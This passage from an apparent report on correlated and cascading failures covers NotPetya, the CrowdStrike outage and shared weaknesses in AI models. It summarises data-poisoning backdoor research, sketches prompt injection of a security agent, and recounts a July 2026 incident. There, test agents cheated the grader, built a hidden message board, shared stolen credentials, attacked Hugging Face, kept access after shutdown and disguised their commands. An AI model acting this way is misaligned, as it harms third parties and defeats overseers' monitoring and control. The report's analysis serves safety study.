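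The plant's own statement, SSE ChNPP's *As for the cyber attack* (2017), fits the narrower account better. It reports that the website was down, mail and file servers were switched off, and some computers used by radiation monitoring staff had partly failed, "without loss of the control function as a whole". Instruments continued to take readings, which showed no change in radiation. Two days after the attack, the automated system that monitors the shelter over the destroyed reactor was working as usual, as were the systems that record workers' doses and control access to the site. The plant had also restarted its website and servers.

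The evidence for how the malware got in is weaker for Chernobyl than for Merck. Merck's investigators and the insurers' consultants traced the infection to one server that ran M.E.Doc. The Chernobyl plant blamed "the cyber attack" and did not describe how the malware got in. M.E.Doc is a plausible route because the plant is a Ukrainian state enterprise, but the malware could also have come through a connection to another infected organisation.

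No one has shown that the damage harmed people's health in either place. The New Jersey Superior Court, Appellate Division noted that there was no evidence that the malware had injured or killed anyone.

### The CrowdStrike update, July 2024

CrowdStrike is an American security company. Its main product, Falcon, includes a program called a sensor, which runs on each customer's computer and watches for attacks. On 19 July 2024, an update to the sensor's Windows version sent more than 8 million machines into a loop of crashing and restarting, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The outage, which involved no attacker, affected airlines, banks and healthcare services, among others, according to Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages*.

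CrowdStrike updates Falcon in two ways. It releases new versions of the sensor infrequently, after long testing that includes Microsoft's certification programme. Between versions, it sends out small files of detection rules so that sensors can quickly recognise new methods of attack. One of these files caused the crash. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) classifies these rules as configuration data and states that they are separate from the AI models that also run on the sensor.

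The underlying mistake dated from February 2024, when CrowdStrike added a new category of rule. The category's definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. This had no effect for five months because every rule in the category had a wildcard in the 21st field, which accepts any value, so the sensor did not need to read that input. On 19 July, the company released two more rules, one of which required a specific match in the 21st field. To check for the match, the sensor read past the end of its list of 20 inputs, treated the data there as a memory address, and tried to read from that address, which was invalid.

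When an ordinary program makes this error, only that program crashes. The Falcon sensor runs partly inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, so all of Windows crashed with it. Security companies like to run software there because it lets them see and block anything that happens on the machine. The sensor also loads early when a computer starts, so that it is running before any malware. As a result, restarting a machine on 19 July usually crashed it again.

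CrowdStrike's developers ran automated tests on the software with 12 fixed cases, all of which had a wildcard in the 21st field. They also ran a stress test, but with a rule designed to match any value. A program called the Content Validator then checked the new rules and passed them because it relied on the definition that listed 21 inputs. Several earlier files in the same category had also gone out without trouble.

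In the terms of the beta-factor model, these layers of protection had a large shared cause of failure, although they looked independent from the outside. The automated tests and the stress test both used a wildcard and so missed the same error, and another wildcard test would have added almost no protection. The validator checked rules against the document that contained the error.

CrowdStrike fixed this particular bug quickly. On 25 July it added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of its list, and by 27 July the software it uses to build the sensor was checking that the number of inputs supplied matched the number expected. It extended its tests to try a specific value as well as a wildcard in each field, and began testing every new rule before release instead of only the first in each category. It also hired two outside companies to review the sensor's code and started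 an independent review of its process from development to release.

CrowdStrike's most important change for limiting common-cause failure is that it now releases new rules in stages, first to a small trial group and then to larger and larger groups. After each stage, it pauses to check for crashes or a surge of false alarms, and can withdraw the rule. Customers also have more choice about when and where they install new rules. A faulty rule should therefore crash some machines rather than millions, whatever the fault is.

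Staging a release makes the last customers to receive it wait longer for protection against a new attack. It also helps only with faults that cause problems soon after release. The mismatch was in the February version of the sensor for five months without causing a crash, so staging that release would not have revealed it.

Recovery took longer than the release of the update. Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it, but did not fix those already stuck in the loop. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the number of Windows sensors online had returned to more than 97% of the previous week's level by 24 July, and to about 99% of the level in the week before the update by 29 July. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so 99% is close to a full recovery.

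### Which of them were cascades?

All four had some element of both mechanisms, in very different proportions.

| Event | Shared cause | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer at Davis-Besse | Unpatched flaw in a database program | From the consultant's server to the corporate network, then to the plant |
| Northeast blackout | Poor tree trimming near transmission lines | From line to line, then across the grid |
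| NotPetya | Altered update to a tax program | From machine to machine within and between networks |
| CrowdStrike update | Faulty file of detection rules | From crashed computers to the services that relied on them |

The CrowdStrike outage was mainly a common-cause failure. The same faulty file crashed each computer directly, so a hospital's machines would have gone down even if every airline's had kept working. The cascades that followed were mostly short, as when check-in computers stopped and flights could not leave. Using a mix of operating systems would have helped. The file was for Windows, so an organisation that ran some of its essential services on another system would have kept those services.

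The blackout was mainly a cascade. Poor tree trimming may have made several of the early failures more likely, but most of the lines and generators that failed that afternoon would have kept running if the first few lines in Ohio had stayed up. The alarm failure doesn't fit either column of the table, because it removed a safeguard and did no harm until there was a problem to warn about.

Slammer and NotPetya were both common-cause failures and cascades. Slammer picked its targets at random, so R, the average number of servers that each infected server went on to infect, was proportional to the number of vulnerable servers on the internet. If half of their owners had installed the patch, R would have been half as large. The shared flaw therefore allowed the cascade to grow. NotPetya was a common-cause failure between Merck and Chernobyl, since neither site's failure led to the other's, but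 within Merck it spread as a very fast cascade.

None of the four cases spread from one of this report's fields to a second and then to the third. The closest was the failure that spread from Merck's computers to its factories and then to the vaccine stockpile, where it stopped.

What people could do depended heavily on how much time they had. Staff at Davis-Besse had most of a day between the first signs of trouble and the loss of the display, and FirstEnergy's operators had an hour between the first major line failure and the fast phase of the cascade. In both cases, the people who could have acted lacked information they should have been given. With NotPetya and CrowdStrike, better information on the day would hardly have helped, because thousands of machines were lost before anyone could have read a warning.

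An analog display, one-way connections, a store of vaccine and hand-held radiation meters limited the damage. Most of these were old-fashioned, and none depended on the networks that had failed. Several are things an organisation might drop to save money once its new system has run well for a few years.

### The failures that nobody studied

These four cases are a poor sample, since they were recorded because they were large or happened somewhere alarming. Investigators seldom write a long report about a worm that a firewall stopped, or a bad update that a company caught in its trial group.

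The Davis-Besse infection nearly escaped public notice. It happened in January 2003, but the NRC first acknowledged it publicly at the start of September, after the news site SecurityFocus had reported it in August. Markey asked the NRC's chairman whether the regulator would have issued its notice if he had not written to ask about the infection. RISI's *Online Incident Database*, which covers industrial security incidents, lists at least four more Slammer infections from 2003, two at American power companies and two in the oil industry. In one of these, an infected laptop shut down a control system in the United Kingdom. All four are much less well known than the infection at Davis-Besse, although that plant was not running at the time.

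If contained failures are missing from the record, spread looks more likely than it is, and the barriers that worked are hidden. Secrecy may make spread look less likely, because companies have reasons to keep quiet about security failures and militaries have stronger ones, so some serious events may be missing too. False nuclear alarms are a partial exception, since several became public decades ago even though nothing came of them. Adding more famous cases, such as the 2010 Flash Crash on the US stock market or the cloud outages of 2025, would not correct the bias, since people remember those failures because they spread.

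Tracing a blackout back to its origin can also make the sequence look inevitable, because each step led to the next. The same steps may have occurred on other days without causing a larger failure, as most of the individual failures at Three Mile Island had before the accident.

The outage records that Dobson and colleagues used are valuable because the utility logged every automatic outage on its lines, including minor ones. Line failures on this grid seldom spread, but a researcher who had only the largest cascades to study would have concluded that they nearly always did. Nobody appears to keep a similar log of failures that cross from one sector to another.

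## Why might AI systems in different organisations fail together?

Slammer, NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage each hit organisations that had little to do with one another but ran the same software. Adopting AI gives organisations more shared dependencies, some of which they cannot easily see.

### What two AI products can share

An alarm-sorting tool for security teams and an order-checking tool for DNA suppliers may run on the same foundation model. Even if they run on different models, the developers probably trained those models on many of the same web pages, so a mistake common on the web can end up in both. Kolt and colleagues point out that AI-written text increasingly enters the public data on which developers train new models, so errors and biases may also compound from one generation of models to the next.

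A defect in a shared model can affect two tools even if they do quite different work. Kolt and colleagues cite research in which models that produced insecure code also tended to give malicious advice and act deceptively in settings unrelated to code.

AI systems in different organisations also contain ordinary software, which can have the same flaws. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, distinguishes systemic from systematic weaknesses. A systemic weakness lies in one component on which much else depends, such as the Log4j software library. A systematic weakness is a mistake that many developers make separately, for example by copying the same insecure code from a popular website. AI coding tools could make systematic weaknesses more common, because one tool writes code for many organisations and may have been trained on code from that website. These weaknesses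 would be hard to trace. A company can find a flawed library by checking a list of the libraries in its products, but it couldn't use that list to find out whether its own code resembles another company's.

Organisations may also share hosting, since many AI products run on computers rented from a cloud company. Lohn suggests that a few AI suppliers could become hubs through which most requests pass, or that small models could run on individual devices without a network. Apple's 2024 agreement with OpenAI combined the two approaches, with a small model on the phone doing what it could and sending harder tasks to OpenAI. In an outage, a system designed this way can still do the easier tasks.

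Customers of a hosted model also share its updates. The supplier can replace the model for all of them at once, which can spread a fault as quickly as a repair. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers at many organisations within hours.

Figures are missing on how many organisations in each field depend on a given AI developer or cloud company, and general market shares are a poor substitute. A DNA supplier that buys a screening tool is the toolmaker's customer, even if the tool runs on another company's model. Counting AI providers can also mislead. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers but reached them all through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to other companies' models. If OpenRouter had gone down, Chen would have lost access to all 67.

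### Losing a service and getting wrong answers

When a shared host fails, many services that depend on it can fail at once, as two outages in the autumn of 2025 showed. On 20 October, a fault in the system that manages internet addresses for an Amazon Web Services database disrupted the company's data centres in northern Virginia, and many websites and apps that relied on them stopped working. On 18 November, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had an outage that began with a file listing the features its machine-learning bot detector uses to tell automated visitors from people. A change to a database roughly doubled the file's size, making it too large for the software that handles traffic, and websites began to return error pages.

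When an AI tool stops working, staff can see that it has stopped and can switch to a backup or check things by hand, if they have kept the means to do so. But a tool that gives wrong answers keeps running, and its users may not notice the errors for months.

Cloudflare's faulty file caused both kinds of failure. Some customers were still on an older version of the traffic software, which did not crash but failed to work out scores and gave every visitor a zero. Websites that had chosen to block bots turned away anyone who scored below a set threshold, so they turned away real people too. In both cases, the fault was in the file supplied to the detector, not in its machine learning.

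Outages and wrong answers also need different remedies. A second supplier on a different cloud protects an organisation from an outage, even if both suppliers' models make the same mistakes. To protect against wrong answers, the organisation needs a second model that makes different mistakes, and such a model may be hard to find.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the records of two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford University's HELM had answers from 71 models to 14,042. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two models chose the same wrong option. They left out the questions both got right because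 any two good models will agree on most of those.

Each HELM question has three wrong options, so two models that picked among them at random would choose the same one a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. Most Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the chance rate to 12.7%, and the average pair agreed 42.3% of the time. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than they would by chance.

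Models from the same developer agreed more often, but not by much. A shared developer added an estimated 2 percentage points to agreement on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face, where a shared base architecture added another 8. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed more often than two average models, by about 13 points on HELM and 5 on Hugging Face. A customer who picks the two most accurate models from different companies may therefore get less variety than they expect.

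Models with different names can also be more closely related than they appear. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Those questions made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

The chance rate is too low a baseline, though, because question writers include wrong options that look right, and two people who had never met would often choose the same one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to the truth than others. Part of the gap between 33% and 60% therefore comes from the questions rather than from anything the models have in common. This matters for explaining the agreement, but less to an organisation that relies on two models to catch each other's mistakes, because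 an error that both models make gets through whatever its cause.

The measure has a more serious limitation for filters that either pass or block an order. Such a filter can be wrong about a dangerous order only by passing it, so two filters that are both wrong always agree. The agreement rate does not measure how often both filters are wrong about the same order, which is the more important quantity.

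Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that counts all the questions and corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would give the same answer. Suppose two models each get 90% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right 81% of the time and both would choose the same wrong option about 0.3% of the time, so the expected agreement is 81.3%. If they actually agree on 88% of questions, their similarity is (0.88 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.36. The score is 0 for independent models and 1 for identical ones. The full version also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

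Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions explained little of the rise, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. More accurate models therefore have a larger fraction of their mistakes in common, though they are not necessarily wrong together more often, because they make fewer mistakes overall. In the beta-factor model, a second component adds less protection as that fraction grows.

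Some measures of correlation are much weaker evidence of shared mistakes than they look. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro when they forecast the probability of 568 events. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Because the outcome is the same for all three models, subtracting it creates correlation even if their forecasts are unrelated. If half of the events happened, two programs that chose their forecasts at random between 0 and 1 would have errors with a correlation of 0.75. The three models may well share mistakes, but a figure of 0.77 is hardly evidence of it. Kim and colleagues' third test, on job applications, has a milder form of this problem because it subtracts the same human rating from every model's score.

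### Three or more models

An organisation that uses several models cannot work out how often they all fail at once just by comparing them two at a time. Suppose that three filters, A, B and C, each miss two of four dangerous orders.

| Dangerous order | Filters that miss it in the first case | Filters that miss it in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B and C | None |
| 2 | A | A and B |
| 3 | B | A and C |
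| 4 | C | B and C |

In both cases, each filter misses half the dangerous orders, and each pair of filters misses exactly one order in common. A researcher who looked only at pairs couldn't tell the two cases apart, but a quarter of the dangerous orders get past all three filters in the first case and none do in the second.

Chen's test of 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, suggests that models all fail together more often than the correlations between pairs imply. All 67 failed on 5.2% of a set of 330 mathematics problems, while statistical models fitted to those correlations predicted 2.1–2.3%. On programming tasks, which Chen graded by running the code, all the models failed on 7.9%.

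The mathematics result depends on 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Some of the 17 may also reflect grading errors, because every model is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong or the grading program cannot read a correct answer. Chen had to regrade the results after finding that an earlier program had misgraded some models. It would be worth having a mathematician check the 17 problems by hand.

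Multiple-choice tests can hide joint failures because some models may guess the right answer. If ten models guess blindly among four options, there is a 94% chance that at least one will be right. When Chen gave the models a set of graduate-level science questions without the options, all of them failed on 12.7% of the questions. However, five AI models graded those answers, and they may have made some of the same grading mistakes.

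Taking a majority vote among AI models may not correct their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often went against it, partly because models shared errors and partly because weaker models could outvote the best one.

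Instead of following the majority, a DNA supplier could hold any order that at least one of its screening models flags. A dangerous order would then get through only if every model missed it, but there would be more false alarms, because one model's mistake would be enough to hold a harmless order. The relevant measure for this rule is how often all the models fail together, which was only 1.6% of the time on the legal questions.

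### When one model checks another

Companies often use a second AI model to check the work of the first. If both models tend to miss the same errors, the check is weaker than it seems.

Goel and colleagues tested this by having nine models judge 39 models' written answers to difficult questions. Each judge marked the answers right or wrong without seeing the answer key. The researchers also gave every model the same questions in multiple-choice form to measure how accurate it actually was and how similar it was to each judge.

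Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One judge, a large Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba, marked a small Qwen model right on 71% of questions and a large Llama model from Meta right on 67%. Yet on the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across all the judges, the correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84. Part of that correlation arose because more accurate models earn higher marks and are also more similar to the judges. After the researchers allowed for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

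Kim and colleagues found the same thing on their leaderboards. Their explanation is that a judge model marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given that answer itself. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same developer, and underrated more accurate models.

In both experiments, the judge could rely only on its own knowledge. A checker with independent evidence should do better. For example, a model reviewing a repair to a program can run the program to see whether it still crashes, so it matters less if the model and the repair's author share a wrong idea about the cause.

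People can also stop shared errors if they form their own views. Spiro tested whether forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus moved towards the models' answers after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They did, but people learning more over time could explain the whole shift. This is only mildly reassuring, because the study had a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. The forecasters were also better than any of the three models, so they had little reason to defer to them, unlike a tired analyst with a queue of alarms.

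### Poisoned training data

An attacker could also try to put the same flaw into several models by poisoning the data that developers collect from the web. The attacker might want to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model reads a particular phrase, called the trigger.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker must control a fixed percentage of a model's training data to poison it. Researchers had generally assumed this was necessary, which would make large models very hard to poison. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents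 into the training data, each consisting of a short piece of ordinary text, the trigger and some gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, which wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text the rest of the time. It needed no more poisoned documents for the largest models than for the smallest, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

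The pattern held for other behaviours. In one experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, the researchers poisoned the examples used in fine-tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model how to respond to requests. The trigger then made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise have refused, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. But fine-tuning data is harder to reach than the web, because an attacker would need access to a developer's own dataset, perhaps through a contractor.

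These results are some way from a working attack on a commercial model. Developers put their models through extensive safety training, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the web data would survive it. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also argues that attackers' main obstacle has always been getting particular pages into a developer's dataset, rather than the number of documents they need. This point seems fair, although Anthropic sells language models and so has an interest in reassuring people. Developers can also inspect their data after the attacker has chosen what to plant.

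The study also did not test whether the same documents could poison models from several developers, but there are reasons to take the possibility seriously. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text of Wikipedia, which many developers use as training data. If several developers collected the same 250 poisoned pages and none filtered them out, their models could carry the same backdoor. Routine tests would not reveal it, because the models would behave normally until the trigger appeared in their input. The attacker could then put the trigger on a website or in an email that many AI systems process, and disable them at about the same time. Even a backdoor that only makes models produce gibberish would be enough to cause an outage. This would be less likely if developers filtered their data in different ways.

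### Is it better for everyone to use the same model?

The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan developed a theory of algorithmic monoculture in 2021, using employers as their example. If several employers each make their own judgement of the same job applicants, a good applicant whom one underrates still has a chance with the others. If they all buy the same ranking software, they all underrate the same applicants. The software may be more accurate than any one employer's judgement, so each has a good reason to buy it, but the employers may hire worse people overall.

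Rishi Bommasani and colleagues extended the argument to AI systems built from shared parts. They suggested that these systems tend to produce the same outcomes, and they were especially concerned about systemic exclusion, in which every employer rejects the same person.

Kim and colleagues simulated employers using language models to screen applicants, with real CVs and job descriptions. Each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 employers chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. With 20 different language models, about 20% got none. If all 20 employers used the same model for the same job, they would interview the same people, and 75% would get none. Some of the applicants who got no interview may have been unsuitable, but the simulation shows that the 20 models' judgements were far from independent.

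However, when the simulation allowed each employer to hire only one person, applicants who found a job were more likely to get one they wanted if all the employers used the same model. The most popular applicants received many offers and took the best, which left the other jobs open. Employers got the worst results from a single model chosen at random, as the theory predicts. They got the best results from the newest model of each company, because those models' greater accuracy more than made up for having more errors in common than a random selection.

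The same trade-off applies to safety checks. Two filters that each miss 2% of dangerous orders, and share half of those misses, let about 1% through. Two independent filters that each miss 10% also let about 1% through. An organisation that replaces a good model with a much worse one for the sake of variety may gain nothing.

This comparison assumes that dangerous orders arrive at random. An attacker will look for and send orders that both filters miss, and can keep using a gap after finding it. Shared misses are therefore more dangerous than their percentage suggests, which is a reason to give diversity more weight in security than in hiring.

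One argument for shared systems is that a flaw needs fixing only once. If everyone hit by Slammer had been using a database hosted by Microsoft, the company could have installed its patch for all of them at once. A single supplier can also afford more testing than most of its customers, and when one customer reports a problem, the supplier fixes it for the rest.

This is a strong argument for hosted models, provided that somebody notices the flaw. It is weaker for models that customers download and run themselves, because the developer cannot repair those copies remotely. The owners have to install the new version, which was the difficulty with Slammer. A central repair can also break something that worked before, which is a reason to release it in stages.

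Lohn suggests that defenders could get some variety from a shared AI system by telling it not to repeat its designs and decisions exactly. This is difficult to arrange among human developers, who often copy and paste. Two companies could then use the same coding tool and receive programs that do the same job in different ways.

Using a language model to write varied versions of a program is a suggestion rather than a tested method, and the evidence is mixed at best. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study which found that code written by a language model varied less than the code it was trained on, and that changing the instructions or the amount of randomness did not solve the problem. Newer models may do better. Surface variety may also not be enough, because programs with different structures and variable names can still fail to check the same input. A company could test this by asking its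 tool for ten versions of a program and trying the same attack on each.

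## How could AI used for cyber defence spread a failure?

Organisations with nothing else in common often buy the same security products, and those products need deep access to the computers they protect. If AI controls part of such a product, both the AI's mistakes and its repairs can reach every machine the product has access to.

### What AI does in network defence

A detector learns what normal network activity or past attacks look like, and scores each new event. Cloudflare, whose 2025 outage began with a faulty file for its bot detector, runs several models that learn from the traffic on its network. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that the company updates these models constantly because attackers keep trying to evade them. Detectors can raise more alarms than analysts have time to read, so another tool may merge duplicates and put the most likely intrusions at the top.

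Some tools also respond to threats. They may lock an account or isolate a machine, cutting its connection to the network so that an intruder cannot use it to reach others. Away from the live network, AI models search software for flaws and can draft patches. People still do much of this work themselves. The developers of PHP, a programming language for websites, use AI to check reports of flaws and group those with the same cause, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch, according to ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026).

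If a tool that sorts alarms puts a real one at the bottom of the list, the mistake usually harms one organisation, and an analyst may still find the alarm later. An isolation tool can disconnect every machine under its control within seconds.

### A false alarm that cuts off healthy machines

A hospital group might have 5,000 computers and a security tool that can disconnect any of them without human approval. Suppose a routine software update makes every computer contact an unfamiliar server. Malware often does the same, so the tool would give each computer a high risk score and disconnect it. This would be a common-cause failure, because the same update triggered every disconnection and no computer infected another. It would become a cascade when the wards could no longer open their patients' records.

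The average rate of false alarms is a poor guide to this danger. Suppose each of the hospital's 5,000 computers has a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm on any given day. If the alarms are independent, the tool disconnects one healthy computer every two days on average, and a technician reconnects it. If a single trigger sets off all the alarms together, the same average rate could mean no false alarms for 27 years and then 5,000 in one morning. An attacker who knew the trigger could also use it deliberately to make the hospital's own defences disconnect its computers.

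Isolation also makes repair harder, because technicians normally fix computers over the network. Cloudflare's customers had a similar problem during the company's November 2025 outage. Most could not log in to its control panel because the login page relied on another Cloudflare service that had failed, according to OSTechNix's *Cloudflare Outage 2025 Explained* (2025). Cloudflare has since promised to remove circular dependencies like this one.

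Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare had another outage, which affected 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Its staff were trying to protect customers from a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, and a change they made to a security tool that their analysts used led to the failure. In both outages, the company had sent a change to data centres in hundreds of cities at once. It released new software in stages, with checks between them, but had exempted this kind of change because defenders wanted to stay ahead of attackers.

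These are the nearest documented cases to the hospital example, but neither was a false alarm by an AI model. The November failure came from a fault in a file the model needed, and the December failure came from a change people made. Both cases are better evidence about how fast defensive updates spread than about how often AI misjudges an attack.

### An agent that takes its access with it

A security agent needs permission to read logs and emails, log in to other computers and change their settings. It also has to read material that attackers have written, such as a suspicious email or the text inside a piece of malware. This combination makes it an unusually good target for prompt injection.

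Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in an email that they know the company's agent will examine. If the agent treats the text as a command, it might create a new account on the mail server and then do the same on the payroll system. Both systems would probably accept the request, since it comes from a genuine account with the right permissions. A firewall may not help either, because the company has set it to let the agent through. The failure can spread to any system the agent's credentials open, so R, the average number of further systems that each failure disables, depends on how much access somebody gave the agent's account when they set it up.

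If a security supplier runs the agent for many customers, the attacker might use one account to get into dozens of companies, much as the Slammer worm got into Davis-Besse through the consultant's private line. Separate credentials for each customer would largely block that route.

### Defences that set one another off

Several automatic defences could also enlarge a disturbance without an attacker or a faulty model. Suppose three hospitals book appointments through one online service. The first hospital's security tool mistakes a burst of requests for an attack and blocks the service. The service automatically resends the failed requests, some of them through a backup connection. The second hospital's tool detects a surge of traffic from an unfamiliar address and blocks that traffic too. The service now has twice as many failed requests to resend, and the surge reaches the third hospital.

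Every tool in this example has followed its rules. The disturbance dies out if each block causes fewer than one further block on average, for instance because the service waits longer each time before it tries again. It grows if the service resends everything at once. The hospitals' staff could resolve the problem with a phone call, but only if the tools act slowly enough to give them time. If all three hospitals have bought the same tool, they also have the same threshold for blocking, so a surge large enough to trigger a block at one hospital will trigger blocks at the others.

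Xing and Lin (2025) argue that such interactions between AI agents arise partly because each agent acts on local information and none has a view of the whole. Their book chapter, *Looking Forward*, is conceptual and includes no experiments.

Ordinary software has already shown parts of this pattern. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email and Teams services failed in many countries for most of a day. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) reports that the causes included a hidden defect in Windows and a spike in traffic as Teams switched to backup systems. The switch was meant to keep the service running, but it added to the load. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) reports that some of Microsoft's early recovery attempts did not work as expected either.

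That outage was one of several in a few days. The US aviation regulator halted flights nationwide after a router replacement overloaded a system, and a hardware fault at the bank JPMorgan Chase delayed payments. Officials said these were not cyberattacks, and none of the causes they gave involved AI. The timing made people suspicious, but CityNews suggests it may have been a coincidence.

People can also mistake a malfunction for an attack. During Cloudflare's November 2025 outage, a system generated a new file every five minutes that was sometimes faulty and sometimes good, so the network kept failing and recovering. Staff at first suspected a huge attack, and the company's status page happened to go down at the same time, which seemed to confirm it. They found the cause within a few hours. An automated tool that misclassified the outage as an attack might have started blocking real visitors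 in the meantime.

### What agents passed to one another in July 2026

The incident at OpenAI in July 2026 left a detailed record of what more than a thousand agents passed to one another, but it was an accident with no comparison group. In an experiment on how errors spread between agents, researchers would plant a mistake in one agent, count how many others repeated it, and compare the result with a group of agents that could not communicate.

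OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability. The test involved tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone and without unrestricted access to the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reviewed the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that some tasks were impossible by mistake, and that agents given these tasks began to look for ways to cheat the program that scored them. The agents found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared service for installing software.

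More than 50 agents were using this improvised message board within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main purpose seems to have been to find out how the scoring program worked.

The agents had quickly found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they expected that program to read the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never added such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully on the first evening. Most of what followed, including the attack, came from their attempts to get round the check they expected.

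This mistaken belief may have cascaded from agent to agent. The agent that started the board passed it on to a newcomer, which went on to coordinate hundreds of others. Of 30 randomly sampled agents, nine had at some point received a task traceable to that coordinator. However, the belief came from a published paper about ExploitGym, and agents running on the same model could have read the paper and separately drawn the same wrong conclusion. In that case the error had a common cause. Telling the two apart would require running the same test without a message board.

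The spread of access is easier to trace. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes how one agent found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the board for the other agents. Agents then ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also used one person's account at a company the report calls Organization 1, mostly to store files, and broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud service. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to Organization 1 beyond that account, and Modal confirmed that its own platform had not been compromised.

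The access also outlasted the agents that had gained it. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that the earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator rights. Shutting down the earlier agents would not have been enough to prevent this.

### How long it took to notice

OpenAI had warnings before the attack. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an earlier ExploitGym test in which agents were already using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after heavy use by agents had knocked out the shared service, responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. They took the service offline, blocked the route the agents had used, and let the tests resume on 7 July. OpenAI acknowledges that its security incident managers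 did not understand the significance of the message board at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also drew attention to this.

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI noticed nothing until 19 July, eight days after the attack began, when a different set of agents triggered an alarm on OpenAI's own network. It connected the alarm to the Hugging Face attack the next day, after the two companies found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials. This was far too slow to contain the attack, since the agents had started by running code in one place at Hugging Face and gained administrator access across several systems in less than 13 hours.

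Both accounts have limits. OpenAI was reporting on itself. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they had only six days at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI chose the period they could study and could remove confidential material. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". In about 7% of the transcripts they checked, an agent had disguised commands it was running, though only on a small scale. This is a concern for defenders who rely on an agent's own log to find out what it did.

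The incident also differs from ordinary cyber defence. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release. OpenAI maintains that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the behaviour, which may be true. But an agent that searches for flaws for a defender needs many of the same skills, and a company that runs hundreds of them may well want them to share their findings. The safest conclusion is that agents meant to work separately can start communicating through a shared service that nobody thought of as a way to communicate.

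### Do AI tools find flaws faster than people can fix them?

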